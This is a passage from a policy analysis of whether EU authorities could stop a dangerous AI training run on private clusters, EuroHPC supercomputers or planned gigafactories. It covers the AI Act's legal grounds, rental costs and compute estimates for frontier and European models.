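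Article 2(8) is binding and the guidelines are not, so the Commission has a weak case for ordering a developer to halt its first training run. It has a better case for asking questions during the run, because the duty to notify makes little sense if the Act does not cover development at all. Once the provider releases the model in the EU, the Commission can also examine the provider's risk management during training.

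The Commission's case is stronger if the company is training a new version of a model it already sells. Under the guidelines, a provider's further development of a model is part of that model's lifecycle. Apollo Research also interprets the exclusion as ending when a company deploys a model internally. On that reading, a developer that used an unfinished model to write its own software might bring the model within the Act before any customer had used it.

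Even then, the Commission would need a measure that covers stopping the training. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's availability on the market, and a model still in training is not on sale. A pause might count as risk mitigation under Article 93, but the AI Office would have to evaluate the model first. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that regulators should clarify which mitigation measures they can require, and suggested restricting internet access as one possibility.

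The Commission could still press the developer in Lyon by warning that it might not be allowed to sell the finished model in the EU. Since the developer wants to sell to drug researchers, it might pause the run voluntarily. A developer that planned to sell only in the United States would have less reason to listen, and the Act might not apply to its model.

### The data centre and the provider

Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, a provider is whoever develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Mistral is the provider of its own models. If Microsoft trained a model on Mistral's chips, Microsoft would be that model's provider and Mistral would only supply the computing, so the Commission would have to address its requests to Microsoft.

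The right to inspect hosting infrastructure does not change this. The Commission demands access from the provider, which then has to arrange it with the data centre. If the data centre refused, the provider might have a defence against a fine for negligence, but the Commission would have no power under these articles to order the data centre to grant access or cancel a job.

The Commission would also have trouble getting help from the data centre's operator. Documents it obtains in formal proceedings may contain business secrets, which it is generally not allowed to disclose. It could ask Mistral to look more closely at a customer, but might be unable to show Mistral the test results that caused its concern. Mistral would then have to decide whether to suspend a paying customer based on a warning it could not check.

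EU law does require large data centres to report their energy use, and the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires operators to protect their systems and report serious incidents. National authorities could act against an operator with poor security, but neither set of rules lets them decide which models the operator's customers may train. Member states also have their own emergency and security powers, which vary by country.

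### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026. When it announced the plan in April 2025, it wanted to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It also wanted to speed up permits for energy-efficient sites and ensure that especially critical public services could use secure, EU-based cloud computing.

These aims would give public authorities more influence over where companies build data centres and which cloud services public bodies buy, but none of them involves stopping a training run. The proposal is also at an early stage. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU still have to agree on a text before it can become law, which took them more than three years for the AI Act.

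Parliament and the Council could use the negotiations to fill the gap between provider and data centre. For example, they could require large data centres to suspend a named customer for 14 days if the Commission had evidence of a serious danger. Such a rule would apply to private clusters and have Parliament's consent, unlike a decision of the Governing Board. But it would work against the Act's main purpose, because investors might prefer to build in a country whose government could not interrupt their customers.

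### Three kinds of computer compared

Suppose the Commission wants to stop the same lawful but dangerous training run on each type of computer.

| | Private cluster | AI Factory machine owned by the Joint Undertaking | Gigafactory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | The model's provider | The host | The consortium |
| Legal ground | Article 93 of the AI Act, or an urgent interim measure | Hosting agreement and access conditions, for the Union's time | Framework Contract, for the Union's time; for commercial customers, only if the contract includes a right to suspend them |
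| Who carries it out | The provider's engineers | The host's administrators | The consortium's technicians, or an anchor customer's staff |
| Ways to resist | Invoke the research exclusion, risk a fine or go to court | The host refuses, the project moves to national time, or the user sues | The project becomes a commercial customer, or the consortium disputes the order |
| Time to take effect | Possibly days for an interim measure; probably months if an evaluation has to come first | Minutes with a cooperative host and a valid rule; months if the host refuses | The same day if the consortium agrees; otherwise uncertain |

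The Commission can also use the AI Act against a developer using a public machine. At JUPITER, for example, it could use the Act to ask the developer to pause while the Joint Undertaking instructed the host to cancel the job.

The interests of whoever receives the order matter as much as its legal ground. Jülich gains little from any one user's project and has good reasons to keep the Joint Undertaking satisfied. If Mistral were training its own model at Bruyères-le-Châtel, it would receive the order, but it would also own the chips, employ the engineers and hope to profit from the model. If the model belonged to a customer, Mistral would have less at stake, but it would still lose income by cooperating, and the Commission could not fine it under these articles for refusing.

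### Renting chips elsewhere

A developer that the Joint Undertaking turned away could apply the next day to Mistral, a specialised cloud company, one of the large American cloud companies, or a data centre outside the EU. In 2025, specialised companies typically charged about $2 to $3 an hour for an H100, and the largest cloud companies often charged more. The table shows what projects of different sizes would pay at €2 and €4 an hour per H100. The delays are rough estimates.

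| Project | Chips at once | Chip-hours | Cost at €2 | Cost at €4 | Plausible delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in Turin, one year | 23 | 200,000 | €0.4 million | €0.8 million | Days |
| Start-up, 60 days | 1,000 | 1.4 million | €2.9 million | €5.8 million | Weeks |
| EUROPA, one year | 1,440 | 12.6 million | €25 million | €50 million | Weeks to months |
| Large developer, 60 days | 8,000 | 11.5 million | €23 million | €46 million | Months, without an existing contract |

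The delay grows with the number of chips needed at once. Cloud companies rent a few dozen chips on demand. A customer that needs 1,000 on one fast network usually has to negotiate a contract, and few data centres keep 8,000 idle. A large developer could split its work between smaller clusters, but the chips would exchange results more slowly and its engineers would have to adapt the software.

Mistral's sales suggest that large blocks of chips are scarce in Europe. Stanciuc reports that Mistral sold a gigawatt of computing, about 23 times the capacity of Bruyères-le-Châtel, before building it. If companies as large as ASML and CMA CGM buy years ahead, a start-up that loses its public allocation may struggle to replace it within days. But these buyers may also have wanted a European supplier, so their purchases do not prove that chips were unavailable elsewhere.

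Withholding public computing time therefore works best against developers with little money. The start-up in Turin pays nothing for its hours on Leonardo and might not be able to raise €400,000, although its project is probably harmless. A company that can train a model that helps plan biological attacks is likely to have investors, an existing cloud contract or its own cluster. If it lost public time, it would face a higher bill and perhaps a few weeks' delay.

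A delay of a few weeks can still be useful. If the Joint Undertaking suspended the 1,000-chip start-up for 14 days and the company then needed six weeks to rent replacements, the AI Office would have eight weeks to question it and ask for access to its model. This works only if the company has no other chips ready. A company that expected a suspension could reserve chips in advance, but would have to pay for them even if it never used them.

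**Chips outside the EU.** A developer can send its checkpoint abroad in hours and rent chips in Norway, the United States or the Gulf, if local law and any export controls allow it. The Joint Undertaking would then have no control over the computing, and most of the world's AI chips are already outside Europe. The AI Act would still apply if the developer later sold the model in the EU, no matter where the model was trained. The Act is therefore more useful against a developer that needs European customers, while withholding time on public computers can affect one that uses European chips but sells its model elsewhere.

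The authorities can also end up knowing less about a project if it moves to a private data centre, which may have no description of the project and does not report its customers' computing hours to the Joint Undertaking. If the developer is still willing to answer questions, the Joint Undertaking might learn more by letting the project continue under close supervision than by sending it to a company that asks fewer questions.

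## How much of a frontier training run the public machines could carry

Withholding a public computer slows the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI models only if the leading developers need that computer. JUPITER is large enough for the final training run of one frontier model. But a leading AI company also needs chips for experiments and for serving its users, and all of Europe's public machines together would be far too small for that.

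### The time needed for one run

The length of a training run depends on the number of operations (individual calculations) it requires and on how fast the chips perform them. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. In practice it achieves only part of that, because it often has to wait for data or for other chips. This part is called utilisation. For a run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation, all of JUPITER would need

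10²⁶ ÷ (24,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 10.4 million seconds, or 120 days.

The table applies the same calculation to other machines and to the shares of them that public authorities can allocate.

| Computer or share | H100-equivalents | Days at 40% utilisation | Days at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's award, at most | 1,440 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Public time at a large gigafactory, phase 1, at €2 per chip-hour | 4,600 | 630 | 1,260 |
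| The Union's half of JUPITER | 12,000 | 240 | 480 |
| All of JUPITER | 24,000 | 120 | 240 |
| The chips Mistral bought with its 2026 loan | 31,000 | 93 | 187 |
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 minimum | 40,000 | 72 | 145 |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 minimum | 100,000 | 29 | 58 |

Using all of JUPITER for 120 days would require both the Joint Undertaking and Germany to agree to exclude every other user. A company would normally have to share the 3,600 chips available to industry, and even with all of them, it would need more than two years to finish the training run.

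The gigafactory figure of 630 days assumes that the public buyers spread their hours evenly over five years. They will have about 200 million chip-hours at a large site, and the run takes about 69 million, worth about €140 million at €2 per chip-hour. They could finish the run in 72 days if the consortium let them use all 40,000 chips at once, but the consortium does not have to agree to that.

### How the assumptions change the result

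The 40% figure is realistic for a well-tuned run, since Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3 on H100s. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumed 15–35% for two Chinese companies that used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. A team new to JUPITER might start near the lower end of that range. At 15%, the run would take about 320 days.

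Utilisation also falls during reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results. The chips spend most of this stage generating the attempts, which uses their calculating power less fully than learning from text does. If a fifth of the operations ran at 10% utilisation and the rest at 40%, JUPITER would need

0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 480 = 192 days.

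However, a developer could finish sooner by using less precise numbers. The calculation assumes 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast. At the same utilisation, that would cut JUPITER's time to 60 days, although training at low precision is harder to keep stable.

The size of the run matters most, because training time grows in direct proportion to it. JUPITER could perform 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, in 12 days, but would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷.

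### What Anthropic's models needed

The American company Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The total includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. JUPITER could therefore have trained several of the year's leading models, if its users had known Anthropic's methods.

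The disclosure covers only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Claude Fable 5.0, which would occupy all of JUPITER for a year. Nesov also guessed 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger model that Anthropic may start training in January 2027. That model would take about five years on JUPITER, or more than 14 months at a large gigafactory with 100,000 chips.

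A European developer might also need more operations than Anthropic to train an equally capable model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The same article reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators lower the threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, because some capable models are trained with fewer than 10²⁶.

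More efficient training lets a public machine carry frontier runs that would once have been too large for it, so withholding the machine could interrupt such a run. But the same run would also fit on Mistral's cluster near Paris and on many clusters for rent. According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for any plan to control AI by monitoring large computers, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be sufficient.

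### Everything besides the final run

Before a company starts the final run, it tests ideas on smaller models, produces synthetic training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went to the final runs of released models. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies.

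These percentages measure spending, so they are a fair guide to how long a programme would occupy a machine. If a 120-day run on JUPITER is 10% of the work, the whole programme takes 1,200 days. If the run is 23% of the work, as at MiniMax, the programme takes about 520 days. Even in that time, frontier models will have advanced.

A company behind the frontier may be able to skip some of the experiments by copying what worked for others. That would make a public machine more valuable to a European follower than to a leader. MiniMax's higher percentage fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

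A finished model needs chips for as long as people use it. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (likely range 1.25 to 2.19 million), more than 70 times the capacity of JUPITER. Anthropic used about 1.19 million, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in two and a half days if it put them all on one run.

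Planned public spending on computing is also far below Anthropic's. The company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The EU and the states plan to spend at least €2 billion over five years on computing time across all seven gigafactories in phase 1, which is about what Anthropic spent every three weeks in that quarter.

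### Gigafactories and the largest private sites

The largest AI data centre in operation, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of power for computing, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about seven times the 150 megawatts that a large gigafactory must have by phase 2, and almost nine times the 120 megawatts required of a medium one. New Carlisle has overtaken Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which led Epoch AI's ranking in September with 946 megawatts.

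The true ratios may be higher because Epoch AI leaves out the power used for cooling, while EuroHPC JU's definition includes the supporting systems. Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain, and it expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

EuroHPC JU expects a large site to need 20–50 megawatts in phase 1 and a medium site 15–30. If the first sites open in late 2028, they will compete with Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 megawatts that year.

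Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and was then the largest AI data centre in the world, according to Epoch AI. A large gigafactory must reach the same size in phase 2, probably more than four years later. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

A consortium that used the full 150 megawatts for Blackwell chips, at roughly 2 kilowatts each, could power about 75,000 of them, equivalent to some 170,000 H100s. That site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 17 days.

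**Combining several sites.** Europe could also link computers at different sites for a single run, which is called distributed training. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) argue that Europe's clusters are individually too small for frontier work but could be combined this way. Anthropic's disclosure, which came after they wrote in July, suggests that JUPITER alone would be enough for some frontier models, but their argument still holds for the largest runs.

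They suggest building on the Joint Undertaking's existing institutions for such a project. But a run spread over JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo would depend on three hosts, and the software would have to work on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Any host could withdraw its chips, although the other two could usually continue more slowly from the last checkpoint.

### Europe's share and the public share

Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes this figure and notes that analysts put the share at 6–7% in early 2025. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) relies on the same project, so it is not independent confirmation. It projects that Europe will stay near 5% until 2031, apart from a brief rise to 8% in 2028, while the United States will have about 70% by then. These figures include Norway, one of Europe's largest hosts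 of AI computing, so the EU's own share is lower.

By comparison, OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

Chip counts are less consistent. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele put Europe's operational capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026, against 1.4 million in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total of 17.1 million, and 5% of that would be about 855,000. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele appear to have counted far fewer data centres, since their total for the whole United States is less than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone. Dividing their European figure by Stanford's world total would therefore be a mistake.

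The public share has to be worked out from the Joint Undertaking's own chip counts. Its eight supercomputers in operation in January 2026, together with JUPITER and two other new machines, have 57,428 GPUs. Even if every one of them were as good as an H100, they would make up

57,428 ÷ 17.1 million ≈ 0.3%

of the world's AI computing, and about 7% of Europe's if Europe has 855,000 H100-equivalents. Many of the chips are older and slower, so the real percentages are lower. Under the narrower European count of 123,000, JUPITER alone would account for about 20%.

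The gigafactories will add much more to Europe's total computing capacity than to the public share. At their phase 1 minimum, the seven sites will have a total of 220,000 H100-equivalents. At €2 per chip-hour, the EU and the states will have bought time equivalent to about 23,000 of them, which is roughly JUPITER's capacity spread across seven sites. The EU's half is about 11,500.

### Models trained on EuroHPC machines

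Universities, computing centres and small companies have trained most of the language models built on EuroHPC computers. Many of these models are meant to improve AI in European languages that American companies have served poorly.

The operations in the table are estimates based on a standard rule of thumb,

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text.

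| Model and lead developer | Computer | Released | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poro 34B, Silo AI and the University of Turku | LUMI | 2024 | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2 × 10²³ |
| Minerva 7B, Sapienza University of Rome | Leonardo | November 2024 | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1 × 10²³ |
| EuroLLM-9B, a European research consortium | MareNostrum 5 | December 2024 | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2 × 10²³ |
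| ALIA-40B, Barcelona Supercomputing Center | MareNostrum 5 | January 2025 | 40 billion | About 7–9 trillion | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| TildeOpen, the Latvian company Tilde | LUMI | September 2025 | 30 billion | 2 trillion | 4 × 10²³ |

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. ALIA-40B, released six months later, took about a twentieth as many, and EuroLLM-9B took less than a hundredth. Operations are only a rough measure of ability, because carefully selected training text can make a small model better than its size suggests. But neither European model was close to the best commercial ones when it appeared, and neither reached the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

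EUROPA could be the first to pass that threshold on public machines. At 40% utilisation, its maximum award of 12.6 million chip-hours provides

12.6 million × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 7.5 trillion tokens. That is a little less than half the training of Llama 3.1, which will be at least three years old when the award ends.

A company that uses public machines can outgrow them. When Mistral released its first model, with 7 billion parameters, in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo for their resources and help. By 2026 it had borrowed enough money to buy more computing power than JUPITER has.

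### Who would lose computing time today

If EuroHPC barred AI work from all its supercomputers, the leading American developers would probably not be affected. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five largest users of AI chips in late 2025, and none of them is known to train its main models on EuroHPC machines. Mistral would still have its own cluster.

The think tank interface notes that the EU designed the AI Factories for smaller companies, researchers and start-ups, and these users would bear the losses. Tilde and the Barcelona centre would have to find other chips for their next models. Some smaller language projects would probably end, because they have few paying customers to help them afford rented chips. EUROPA would lose more computing time than any other single AI project, although Domyn may be able to replace that time.

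A dangerous project on these machines today would probably be small too. A specialised model for biology or hacking might need only 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the frontier run. Training it would take 29 days on 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation. The Joint Undertaking could interrupt the run if it knew what the model was for, but the developer could rent the same computing elsewhere for about €1.4 million.
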